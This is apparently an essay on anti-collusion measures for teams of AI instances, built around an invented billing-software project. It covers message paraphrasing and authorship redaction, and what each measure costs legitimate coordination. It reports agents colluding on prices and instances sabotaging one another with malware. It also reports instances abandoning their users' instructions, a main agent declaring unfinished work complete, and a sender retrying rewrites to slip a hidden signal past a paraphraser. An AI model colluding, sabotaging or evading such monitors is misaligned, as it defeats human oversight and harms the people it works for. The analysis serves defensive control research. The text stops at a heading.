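# Anti-collusion measures and their cost to legitimate coordination among AI instances

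## What anti-collusion measures are and what honest teams need

Anti-collusion measures are restrictions on what copies of an AI model can see and what they can tell one another. Developers who cannot be sure that a model is well-intentioned can use them to keep its copies from working together against the people who run them. A developer might have a second model reword every message between two copies, remove the sender's name, show each copy only some of the project files, or cap the length of a message. These restrictions can also make it harder for honest copies to do a shared job, because they too must exchange information.

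### One model, many instances

An instance is one running copy of an AI model, with its own task and context. The context is the text the instance can currently read: its instructions, messages, files and earlier work. Instances of the same model have identical trained parameters, but none can see another's context unless someone passes it on.

A single instance does one thing at a time, which is slow on a big project, and its context holds a limited amount of text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that teams of instances do best where much of the work can run in parallel or where the information exceeds a single context. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, an account of work at the coding-tool company Cursor, Lin suspects that saving context matters more than running in parallel. An instance working alone must hold both the overall goal and the details of its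 current step in the same context, and Lin thinks this is why long solo runs drift.

Usually, an orchestrator instance divides the task and gives each subagent one part. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes this arrangement in a project to turn a branch of mathematical physics into machine-checked proofs. The orchestrator chooses the subagent's role, writes its instructions, attaches background notes, and picks the files it will work on and the model that will run it. The subagent then works without access to the orchestrator's conversation, and its output goes back into the project when it finishes. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) points out that because subagents start with so little information, the same information often has to be repeated across contexts. Teams can be large. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes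 a run in which a main agent wrote the common code for a command-line program and then assigned 22 commands to 20 subagents, which all started within 11 seconds.

As a running example, suppose a developer gives a dozen instances of one model five days to write billing software. An orchestrator splits up the job. Some instances write code, and others review it before it enters the shared codebase. Anthropic has found that models tend to lose coherence as their contexts fill, so no instance works for the full five days. Every few hours there is a handoff, in which one instance stops and a fresh one continues from whatever notes and files the old one left.

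The billing project is invented, but Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a real one much like it. Sixteen instances of Claude worked on one codebase for two weeks and produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions, each of which began with an empty context. One instance had the job of criticising the design, and another looked after the documentation.

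### Why copies might collude

Training can leave a model with aims that its developer did not intend, and developers have no sure way to check. An instance is untrusted if nobody has established that its intentions are good. It may be aligned, meaning it pursues what its developer wants, or misaligned. The same training produced every instance of the model, so if training has made one misaligned, the others probably are too, and each would have likely partners for collusion.

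Those partners might also need very little discussion to settle on a joint plan if they already make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that only context, surrounding software and the underlying model distinguish one agent from another, so agents alike in all three tend to act alike. When 30 agents built on one model started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name.

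Agents can also collude without bad training. Anthropic also put three to eight agents into a pricing game, where they had the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. With no direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. *Colosseum* (2026) tested cooperative teams instead of markets. It gave two agents with ordinary, harmless instructions a secret channel, and compared the outcome with a control in which every agent used one public channel. The pair gained an advantage in about 58% of the models tested. Any gain above zero counted, so the figure measures how common the tendency was and gives little indication of its strength.

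### The boundary problem

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, define collusion very broadly, as undesired cooperation. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) discusses another definition, under which agents collude if they act to benefit jointly at a victim's expense. The paper objects that the formal version of this definition requires intention, and proposes that it is enough for at least one outsider to end up strictly worse off.

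Collusion is coordination among AI instances against the wishes or interests of the people they work for, whether or not anything like intention is behind it. Legitimate coordination serves the assigned task, and those people would approve of it if they saw it.

These definitions are hard to apply to an actual message. In the billing project, an instance that has written the currency-rounding code might tell its reviewer that the rounding test sometimes fails on unchanged code, that the fault lies in the test server, and that the reviewer can ignore it. If this is true, the message saves an hour of pointless searching. But the writer may have planted a flaw in the rounding code, and the reviewer, a copy with the same aims, may take the message as a request to let the flaw through. The words are identical in both cases, so someone would have to rerun the test and trace the failure to tell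 them apart, which is the work an honest message saves.

Sometimes whether a message is collusive depends entirely on facts outside the conversation. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) contains rules for classifying messages between simulated vendors. A proposal to pool an order for a volume discount counts as neutral because the vendors are tiny customers of suppliers that serve thousands of others. A proposal to charge the same price for Coke counts as collusion because the vendors are the only sellers available to anyone who walks up to their shared location. If two buyers big enough to dominate a supplier made the same proposal to pool an order, they would be forming a cartel.

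Idowu and colleagues use the term "boundary problem" for the difficulty of separating beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion. They think solving it may require a separate baseline of normal behaviour for each field, and they concede that new uses of AI may have no such baseline. Agents with shared training can also behave alike without coordinating, so an observer who saw 18 identical branch names could easily suspect an agreement that didn't exist. A developer who cannot reliably tell harmful messages from beneficial ones can only use measures that affect all of them.

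### Four measures and their human models

In paraphrasing, a separate model rewords a message before delivery to remove any signal hidden in the exact wording, while trying to keep the meaning. Redaction removes or masks parts of a message, such as its author, style or details, to make it harder for instances to recognise one another or pass on a revealing detail.

Siloing gives each instance only part of the information available to the whole team. This makes it harder for an instance to plan around the rest of the project or to check that a partner is keeping to a bargain. Restricted communication may allow only certain message formats or recipients, or set a message budget, which limits how much one instance may send another.

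Most of these ideas have a long history among people. In an open auction, bidders can signal to one another through their bids and punish anyone who breaks ranks. Sealed bids prevent this and let a cartel member undercut the agreed price without immediate detection. Idowu and colleagues propose that AI agents likewise submit their actions without seeing what the others are doing. They also describe how the European Commission got container shipping companies to stop announcing non-binding future prices, because the announcements let each company see what the others intended to charge. The AI counterpart is to give agents different, partly overlapping views of a situation, or only delayed and aggregated reports. Agencies also rotate their staff so that no overseer grows too familiar with the firms they supervise, and changing AI agents' pseudonyms would similarly hinder lasting partnerships.

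Separation of duties is the measure closest to the billing project. People who do the work should not control the people who check it, and having different instances write and review code follows the same principle. This restriction can also improve the work. Anthropic found that agents readily praise their own mediocre work and that a separate evaluator is easier to make sceptical. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that, for the coding agent Devin, review worked best when the reviewer began with none of the coder's context.

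Sealed bidding is a less suitable model for programmers on one project, who are supposed to talk to each other. Bidders are supposed to be rivals, and an honest bidder loses little by not hearing from the others. Idowu and colleagues suggest that task-specific message formats can leave legitimate work intact, but they also name lost efficiency as the main challenge for structural measures, since limits on communication hinder legitimate cooperation as well as collusion. Their paper is conceptual, and they call for experiments that measure both effects.

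### What an honest team has to share

Most of what is known about the information a team needs comes from ordinary multi-agent programming. The studies and engineering accounts below record what happened when information failed to arrive, which gives some idea of what a restriction could do, although they did not test anti-collusion measures.

Honest teams most clearly need to agree on exact names and values. Li and colleagues describe a project in which one subagent wrote a function that returned file permissions as an integer, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". Other tests assumed different function signatures, and the first combined test run produced nine failures. In the billing project, one module might store amounts in cents while another reads them as euros, making every invoice wrong by a factor of a hundred.

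Instances also need the reasons for one another's decisions. Yan argues that actions carry implicit decisions, about style or the handling of unusual cases, which can clash with what a parallel agent has silently assumed. At Cursor, planners built the same concept twice in different ways when they did not know about each other, and fought over the same files when they did. Lin's team had the agents record decisions in shared design documents. An agent that changed core code also left a comment explaining why. The change broke whatever depended on the old design, and agents that hit the resulting errors could read the comment and adapt their own parts.

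Degrees of confidence are easier to lose, because a report of finished work reads much the same whether or not anyone has checked the work. In another run that Li and colleagues examined, the main agent combined four subagents' modules and tested the ordinary output but not the error output. It declared the task complete even though it knew that the error messages were simplified and that one argument was parsed differently from the original. A reviewer of the billing code would want to know which parts the writer had tested and which it only expected to work.

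Warnings keep other instances from trying what is already known to fail. When stuck on a bug, Carlini's instances often kept a running document of failed approaches. The orchestrator in the tensor network project could attach a list of statements known to be false, with counterexamples.

Information about unfinished work matters most at a handoff. Li and colleagues found a case in which new subagents received the same brief as the stalled ones they replaced, but none of the earlier findings. The new subagents therefore reread the same source code and repeated the same probes. When the deadline arrived after four such attempts, the project contained a configuration file but no program.

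Li and colleagues reviewed 1,062 runs in which the main agent could create subagents and labelled 804 instances of failure. Problems with shared context accounted for 75 of them (9.3%), compared with 26.5% for agents writing over the same or related files. But nobody was holding information back in those runs, so the 9.3% figure is little evidence of how often such problems would occur in a team whose communication was restricted. Communication also doesn't guarantee coordination. *AECP* (2026) summarises an earlier benchmark, CooperBench, in which some agents never established the information a joint decision required, while others received a partner's plans and failed to act on them, or promised changes and never made them. Restricting messages would directly worsen only the first of these problems, the missing information.

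### A cost the developer pays either way

The coordination cost of a measure is the quality, time or computation that an honest team loses because of it. Running the same team with and without the measure shows this loss directly. Another useful comparison is with the single-agent baseline, the result when one instance has all the information and does the whole task alone.

The main difficulty is that the developer does not know whether the instances are aligned, and the restriction hampers their work either way. It may prevent serious harm if they are misaligned, but if they are honest, it only delays the billing software or leaves more faults in it. The developer cannot solve this by restricting only the misaligned instances, because a developer who could identify them would be unlikely to use them at all.

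Collusion is only one way a group of agents can go wrong. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), William Anderson argues that efforts to avoid collusion are in tension with efforts to avoid miscoordination and conflict. He wrote it for the Cooperative AI Foundation after several cases of agents coordinating without permission. His argument is mainly about training. Agents that learn to cooperate fully may defer too readily to a group, which makes large-scale collusion more likely. Agents that learn to compete may exploit one another, and those that learn to resist exploitation may keep pursuing their current goal and become harder to correct. Anderson wants agents to benefit from coordination without secretly colluding, but he thinks researchers are far from knowing how to strike that balance.

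Restrictions on messages create a similar tension, as one of Anthropic's experiments suggests. Three instances of the same model were each told to convert a program into a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They soon mistook one another for saboteurs and retaliated with sabotage, in some cases using self-replicating malware. Many of the runs that ended well did so because the instances left messages in files and in the project's change log, explained their conflicting orders and agreed on a truce. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended that way. Without those messages, a truce would have been much harder to reach. But in several of the Mythos 5 runs, the instances settled the conflict with a performance contest they had devised, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions.

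## Paraphrasing messages

Paraphrasing lets instances write to one another about anything and changes only the wording of their messages. Suppose a reviewer in the billing project finds a possible fault in the code that searches old invoices. The reviewer writes to the orchestrator, "This may corrupt the index." A separate model, the rewriter, rewords the message, so the orchestrator receives something like "There is a risk that this will damage the index" and never sees the original. The rewriter also rewords any reply before the reviewer receives it.

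A rewriter that sees only the message may be unable to identify what "this" refers to, and would then have to keep the vague word or guess. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a single model's reasoning, but there the paraphraser receives the reasoning so far and any other relevant context. Access to the reviewer's files would help, but the rewriter would then have far more to read for each message. The developer also has to decide how heavily to reword. Swapping a few synonyms leaves most of the sender's phrasing in place, while rebuilding every sentence gives the rewriter more chances to make a mistake.

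Researchers have mostly measured the effects of rewording on single questions, sentences and documents, not on messages within a working team. Their results show what a rewriter is likely to damage, but not how much it would delay the billing software or lower its quality.

### Wording that matters to the recipient

A rewriter has to change a message's wording without changing its meaning, and which details count as meaning depends on the reader. If `invoice_total_v2` becomes "the new invoice total", a manager skimming a progress report loses nothing, but an instance that has to call the function can no longer find it. Error text is useful partly because a programmer can search the code for the exact phrase. A rounding threshold of 0.005 is useless if it is rewritten as "a very small amount". Hedges also need to be kept, because if "may" becomes "will", a recipient that would probably have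 tested for a fault first may go straight to repairing it.

Language models have difficulty reproducing long exact strings. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, point out that grammar and general knowledge constrain an ordinary sentence, whereas nothing in a list of arbitrary digits shows that one of them is wrong. They asked 11 open-weight models to copy long decimals into a Python program. With 100 numbers, about 41% of 2,200 runs reproduced every number exactly, and with 300 numbers, no run did. Few messages contain that many long decimals, but a billing team might well exchange tables of tax rates or test values.

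Models also tidy up what they copy. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) found that models transcribing images of documents corrected scrambled words and other odd strings. *TimeStampEval* (2025) warns that a model may shorten "will not" to "won't" even when the prompt demands a verbatim quote. If a reviewer reports that a database column is named "adress", a rewriter that corrects the spelling removes the point of the message.

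A rewrite that is clear to one model can also mislead another. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) found that receiving models misinterpreted the same messages at widely different rates, and that their ranking changed between datasets. A developer who changes the receiving model would therefore need to test the rewriter again.

Rewording does much less harm to self-contained text in ordinary language. In *TEMPER* (2026), plain rewording of maths problems changed the accuracy of 18 models by about 1% on average, in no consistent direction. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested something closer to what a reviewer does: models read the record of an agent's work and tried to find the step where it went wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 found 58.6% of the errors in the original records and 58.9% after another model had reworded the reasoning at that step. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent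 Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), thorough rewording raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 0.331 to 0.358, possibly because the model had memorised the original questions. Light rewording lowered it slightly, to 0.326.

These averages can hide individual failures. According to *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave wrong answers to paraphrases of 4.4% of the questions it had answered correctly in their original wording, compared with 21.5% for the older GPT-3.5. Some of those answers would probably have changed if the researchers had asked the original questions again. Even so, gains on other questions can offset these errors in a test score, whereas an invoice with the wrong tax rate is still wrong if its format is correct.

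### Changes in expressed certainty

The most direct evidence on hedges comes from Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They define certainty distortion as a change in how certain a text sounds after a model rewrites it with the aim of preserving its meaning. If c(x) is the certainty that text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change for one pair of texts is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original).

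The distortion rate is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts directly instead of measuring c for each one separately. Without being told which text was the original, the model chose a point on a five-point scale. It then repeated the comparison with the order reversed, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as no change. They also had 129 people judge a sample of 240 pairs. The people agreed with one another only weakly, but the model's verdicts followed their average opinion more closely than a typical individual's did. The distortion rates are therefore a reasonable guide to how readers in general would interpret a text, though two readers could easily disagree about a particular message.

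Five models paraphrased 397 one-sentence scientific findings and changed the expressed certainty in 37.5% (GPT-5.4 nano) to 64% (Llama 3.3 70B) of them. For sentences from radiology reports, the range was 24.3% to 38.3%. The study's highest figures, up to 75.3%, come from a separate task in which the models rewrote findings as if for *The New York Times*. Journalistic writing tends to use stronger verbs, so the paraphrasing figures are a better guide to how often a rewriter told to preserve meaning would change the certainty.

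Across the study's tasks, most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The harm to a team depends on the message. A warning that becomes too certain may lead another instance to waste an hour repairing something that works. If "the tests probably cover this" becomes "the tests cover this", nobody writes the missing test and the fault may reach customers.

A bigger rewriter would not necessarily solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 distorted 27.4% of the radiology sentences, and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 distorted 29.1%. GPT-5.4 distorted 19%, more than GPT-5.4 mini at 11.1%. Belem and colleagues' results for whole documents are somewhat reassuring. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims in academic abstracts and only 2% to 5% of the sentences in radiology reports. Messages between instances are often longer than a sentence, so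 these lower rates may be more realistic. But the document tests mixed paraphrasing with other tasks such as simplification, and Belem and colleagues had not validated that scoring method as thoroughly.

### Several rewrites in a row

Information often passes through several instances in a long project. The reviewer's warning might go to the orchestrator, then to the instance responsible for the search code, and then to whichever instance takes over that code. If every message goes through the rewriter, the warning is rewritten three times, in addition to any changes the instances make when they pass it on.

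In an invented example, a reviewer writes, "Calling `rebuild_index()` during an import may corrupt the index. I saw this once in 40 runs." The first rewrite is harmless: "Running `rebuild_index()` while an import is in progress could corrupt the index, which happened in one of 40 runs." The second reads, "Rebuilding the index during an import can corrupt it, as testing has shown." This drops the function's name and the count, and makes a single observation sound like an established fault. The third reads, "Index rebuilds during imports corrupt the index." Its recipient sees no reason to run a test and spends half a day redesigning the import code. The drift could also understate the problem. "Index rebuilds during imports were reliable in nearly all test runs" is true of 39 runs out of 40, but a busy instance would ignore it.

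*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) is an early study of such chains. Most of its experiments translated English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. By the tenth round of one experiment, a story about a lorry driver who received a fine had become a story about a bus that received one. In another experiment, models rephrased 30 news articles 100 times, with instructions to preserve the full meaning. Similarity to the original wording fell quickly, while factual accuracy declined more steadily and was still falling at the end. Chains that alternated between models lost more than chains that used only one. The models were old and small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and most messages would go through far fewer than 100 rounds.

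Newer models can do much better with facts. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) passed briefs containing twelve invented facts, such as names, deadlines and prohibitions, through six successive rewrites. Each rewriter saw only the previous version and was told to pass on everything. DeepSeek V4 Flash kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every message format tested, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept between 61% and 82%, depending on the format. The gap matters because a developer who distrusts a model is unlikely to use another instance of it as the rewriter, and may have to use a smaller or older model.

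Instructions make a large difference too. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, told each instance of Gemini 3 Flash to share the important parts of a news article with the next. That instruction invites omission, so the results are a poor estimate of how much strict paraphrasing would lose, but they show what a model drops first. The place name survived all 100 steps in every chain. Half of the hedges were gone after one step, and half of the percentages within three. In a second experiment, ten texts that ranged from very tentative to extremely assertive all ended up sounding moderately confident. A team whose messages converged like this would struggle to tell a guess from a tested result.

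*Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) also found that rephrasing degrades fine detail first. After five rounds, the notes were still as useful as before for predicting whether a patient would return to hospital, but they had become steadily worse for assigning detailed diagnostic codes. A rewriter could similarly preserve the orchestrator's general picture of the project while removing details the programmers need.

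Repeated paraphrasing can keep changing how much certainty a text expresses. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With the scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first paraphrase. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per hundred words, so later paraphrases had more to remove, though Belem and colleagues do not claim to have established the cause. A cautious reviewer's notes would probably also contain many expressions of uncertainty.

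### How small error rates add up

A rewriter with a low error rate can still do damage if it handles enough messages. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a check of 400 paraphrased test questions. The paraphrasing model had instructions to preserve every number, but in 13 of the paraphrases (3.25%) the numbers differed from those in the original. Some changes may have been harmless, such as replacing a small sum with its answer, and another rewriter would have a different rate, so the figure is only an illustration.

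Let p be the chance that one rewrite changes a number. If errors are independent, the chance that n rewrites change none is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.0325, the chance that every number stays unchanged is 85% after five rewrites and 52% after 20. The formula applies equally to one message rewritten 20 times and to 20 messages each rewritten once. If the billing team exchanges 1,000 messages, each rewritten once, about 32 will arrive with changed numbers.

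Independence here means that each rewrite has the same chance of introducing an error, whatever happened in the others. This is rarely quite true. For example, a rewriter that rounds small decimals will do so every time, so its errors will cluster in messages about rounding. The expected total of 32 depends only on the average error rate, so it holds without independence, but the errors could all fall on one module.

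Rewriting a message repeatedly often does less harm than the formula predicts. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) found that models which always choose the most probable next word soon fall into short cycles. Qwen2.5 7B, for instance, alternated between "begin" and "start" in one sentence and changed nothing else. When models chose words with some randomness, they kept producing new sentences for longer.

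*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) reports a similar slowdown in losses when models edit documents instead of paraphrasing. Models made a change to a document, reversed it, and went on to the next change. GPT-5.4's documents scored 94.3% for similarity to the original after two edits and 71.5% after 20. If every two edits had lost the same proportion as the first two, the score would have fallen to about 56%. Early results were still a poor guide to later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were within half a point of each other after two edits, but finished at 48.3% and 64.1%. A developer choosing a rewriter should therefore test it over as many rewrites as a message is likely to go through.

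The formula can overestimate accuracy within one long message. Haque and colleagues found that the chance of copying each number correctly fell as the list grew. Later rewrites usually don't repair an error, either. When Zeng replaced a name with a wrong one halfway through the small model's chains, the wrong name was still there three rewrites later in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. The wrong name did no detectable damage to the other facts in the message.

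### Delay and computation

Paraphrasing adds at least one model call to every message, and the recipient has to wait for it. In Zeng's tests, one careful rewrite of a twelve-fact brief took DeepSeek V4 Flash about 280 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), roughly half of them in hidden reasoning. A thousand such rewrites would take about 280,000 tokens. If each took five seconds and the recipients did nothing while they waited, the team would lose 83 minutes of working time in total, which is little for a dozen instances working for five days.

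If the developer paraphrases only direct messages, instances can still communicate through code comments and design documents. Paraphrasing text in shared files too would address this, but it would make legitimate coordination considerably harder. Programmers reread these files constantly, and each reworded comment may no longer match the code. Misunderstandings also take time to clear up, especially because the question and the answer must both be paraphrased.

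### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to tell the rewriter to keep names, numbers and codes exactly as they are. With this instruction, Zeng's stronger model preserved every fact through six rewrites, while the small model kept 96% of the facts after the first rewrite and 82% after the sixth. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* found that explicitly telling models to leave errors alone reduced unwanted corrections by roughly 30% to 50% but did not eliminate them, and slightly increased mistakes on clean text.

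It is safer to keep long lists and code away from the rewriter. Ordinary software can replace code blocks, file names and values with numbered markers, then restore the originals after the rewriter has paraphrased the prose. Haque and colleagues likewise recommend leaving exact copying to conventional tools and using a checksum (a short number computed from the data) to detect any change. This protects the strings, but the rewriter can still attach the right value to the wrong setting. Zeng's scores suggest that the small model sometimes made this kind of error, keeping names and values but garbling the relations between them. Verbatim passages also keep any hidden signal intact, so each exemption weakens the protection that paraphrasing is meant to provide.

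Software can't protect hedges as easily, because they have no exact form. Belem and colleagues added instructions to their paraphrasing prompt telling models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing, and keep the original degree of certainty. This lowered the distortion rate for scientific findings from 50.6% to 40.1%, averaged across models. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, which removes the overall bias, but two messages in five still sound more or less certain than their authors intended. A reviewer can avoid part of the problem by reporting evidence along with the hedge, because a count such as "once in 40 runs" can go through the verbatim route.

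Making the rewriter's choice of words less random kept the facts more stable in Mohamed and colleagues' translation chains. But Belem and colleagues found that removing the randomness increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly by making texts sound more certain. A developer who tuned the rewriter only for factual accuracy could therefore make it worse at preserving hedges.

The developer could also let the sender see the new version and object before delivery. The reviewer knows what it meant by "this", and could point out that the function's name had disappeared. This check adds at least one more model call, and a model may miss small changes that matter. Laban and colleagues give the example of a recipe in which 200 grams of butter becomes 800. General-purpose similarity measures, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, accounted for at most 25% of the variation in scores from their own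 checks, which they had built for each type of document. A misaligned sender could also keep rejecting versions until one happened to carry its signal. To prevent this, the developer could limit the number of objections, or have a trusted model compare the two versions and reject those that change a fact or a hedge. Belem and colleagues suggest a similar automatic check for certainty, but their human judges agreed only weakly, so it would sometimes reject acceptable wording.

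Training may help models cope with reworded text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* reports that paraphrasing a model's reasoning can moderately lower its performance without training, but that current models tolerate some forms of paraphrasing after training. According to *Section 4b*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, models retrained on paraphrased reasoning solved about 86% of a set of maths problems, as did models retrained on the original reasoning. But a model that reads a paraphrase of its own reasoning still has the original problem and can rework a garbled step. An instance that receives a reworded warning about code it has never seen may have nothing to check the warning against.

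## Redacting authorship and details

Redaction, unlike paraphrasing, leaves most of a message in the sender's own words. The billing team's developer could use it to hide which instance or model wrote new code, making it harder for a reviewer to be lenient with a partner. The developer could also remove details such as customer names, file paths or the list of tests a reviewer plans to run. A misaligned writer who had the list of tests could plant a flaw that none of them would find. Both kinds of redaction also hinder an honest team, because an instance has trouble judging how far to trust a message without the author's name and may be unable to act on it without the details.

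### Recognising unsigned work

A name alone can change how a model judges a piece of writing. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with three commercial models, in which labelling blog posts as Claude's raised their scores and labelling them as Gemini's lowered them. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), revealing model names also raised some agents' scores and lowered others'. Ordinary software can easily delete a name, but it has to find every copy. In the billing project, authors' names might also appear in code comments and the change log. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that hiding names at only one stage of a discussion gave a misleading estimate of their influence, because effects in opposite directions cancelled out.

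Writing style can also reveal an author. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5.2, which remained recognisable without its name because its analyses kept repeating the phrase "not verifiable as stated". If every instance in a team runs on the same model, a reviewer can assume that a copy of itself wrote the code, and redaction can conceal only which copy.

Models favour their own answers even when they aren't told which ones are theirs. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight unsigned answers to each question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers showed the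 names on 200 of the questions, the average gap fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15, so hiding names did not reduce the bias. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear how often the favoured answer was worse.

### Editing out the author's style

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested whether small edits could weaken a model's preference for its own answers. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Each model chose one of four options and gave a reason. A model acting as judge then read the passage, its own answer and a competitor's, and picked the better answer. The researchers kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. They also showed each pair in both orders and discarded any verdict that changed with the order.

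They define self-preference as harmful when the judge picks its own answer even though the competitor's is objectively better. They have also called this collusion, a much narrower meaning than coordination against the wishes of the people in charge. Their measurement would include a judge that merely repeats its own mistake but not two instances that agreed to hide a flaw in the billing code.

In the main experiment, a separate model replaced just two words of the judge's answer with synonyms to disguise the author. The table shows the effect on four of the judges. The middle columns give the share of harmful cases in which the judge still chose its own wrong answer.

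| Judge | Original answer | Two words replaced | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.2% | 66.5% | −0.26% |
| Kimi K2 | 71.2% | 67.8% | +2.34% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 71.7% | 68.6% | +2.33% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% | 36.1% | +0.05% |

The edit removed between three and seven percentage points of harmful self-preference but left most of it in place. Overall accuracy, which includes cases where the judge's own answer was the right one, rose for six of the nine judges tested, and the largest fall was 2.8%, for DeepSeek V3, one of the stronger judges. People who compared 500 answers with their edited versions found no difference in quality.

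Mahbub and Feng tried a more thorough edit, having the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer so that both answers would sound like its own, but harmful self-preference increased. They think that once style no longer separated the answers, the judge chose the one it agreed with. If so, disguising the author of the billing code would not help much when the reviewer shares the writer's mistaken belief about how rounding works. The judge reworded only one of the two answers, and in its own style, so a separate rewriter that reworded both in the same way might do better.

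The researchers also tried to restyle computer programs without changing what they did. Accuracy in harmful cases rose in eight of the 12 pairings of a judge with a competitor and stayed the same in the other four. For example, when Llama 3.3 70B judged its own faulty code against correct code from GPT-4o, its accuracy rose from 39% to 50%. The researchers had to discard about 2% of the restyled programs because they produced different output from the originals. A developer could show the restyled code only to the reviewer and put the original into the billing software, but the reviewer's comments would then refer to lines the writer had never seen.

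Some of this apparent favouritism may be ordinary error. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparisons but replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge that chooses this answer just as often is struggling with the question, not favouring its own work. On QuALITY, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Two smaller judges gave other models' wrong answers a higher probability than their own. Across all the repeated experiments, only about 10% of the measured bias remained, though larger models tended to retain more. A reviewer that passes a copy's faulty code may therefore be unable to see the fault. Hiding the author would not fix that, but using a different model as the reviewer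 might.

### What honest teams gain and lose

Hiding authorship can improve honest work. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied agents that answer a question, see another agent's answer, and then answer again. Let D be the share of disagreements in which an agent switches to its peer's answer, minus the share in which it keeps its own. In their model,

D = [(b_peer − b_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / B.

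Here b is how strongly the agent already believed each answer, w is the weight it gives an answer because of who wrote it, and B is the total of its beliefs after the update. If the agent cannot tell which answer is its own, the two weights must be equal, so only its prior beliefs affect the update.

In 18 of 20 combinations of model and test, the labels made agents defer more to their peers. On medical questions, Qwen2.5 32B adopted its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements when it saw the labels and in 51% when it did not. Hiding the labels made it 64.3% less likely to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one, but also 14.9% less likely to switch from a wrong answer to its peer's correct one.

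Weighting sources equally makes sense if they are equally reliable, which is roughly true of copies of one model answering the same question. Anthropic tested what happens when one source is much worse than the others. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. Four scripted scouts sent it reports on partly overlapping facts, and one scout lied about relevant facts at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

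Anthropic compared the listener with two simple strategies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" ignores a scout once its reports have contradicted those of two others, and leads to better decisions. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

The listener always knew which scout had sent each report. Anthropic did not test unsigned reports, so any conclusion about redaction is an inference. Without some way to connect reports from the same source, the listener could not learn who lies. It could still notice when two reports about the same road disagreed, so the loss would appear on roads that only one scout could see. If one of four scouts lies half the time, and each is equally likely to have sent the report, an unsigned report has a 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 chance of being false. A listener that knows the sender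 and has already identified the liar can rely fully on the honest scouts and treat the liar's reports as equally likely to be true or false.

A similar problem could arise in the billing project without any dishonesty. An instance whose context is nearly full might keep reporting that tests have passed when it has not run them. If messages are signed, the orchestrator can start checking that instance's reports after the second false one. Otherwise it has to check every instance's reports or accept some false ones. Unsigned messages can also make evidence look stronger than it is, because three warnings about the same database fault might all come from one instance rather than from three that each saw it.

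### Stable pseudonyms

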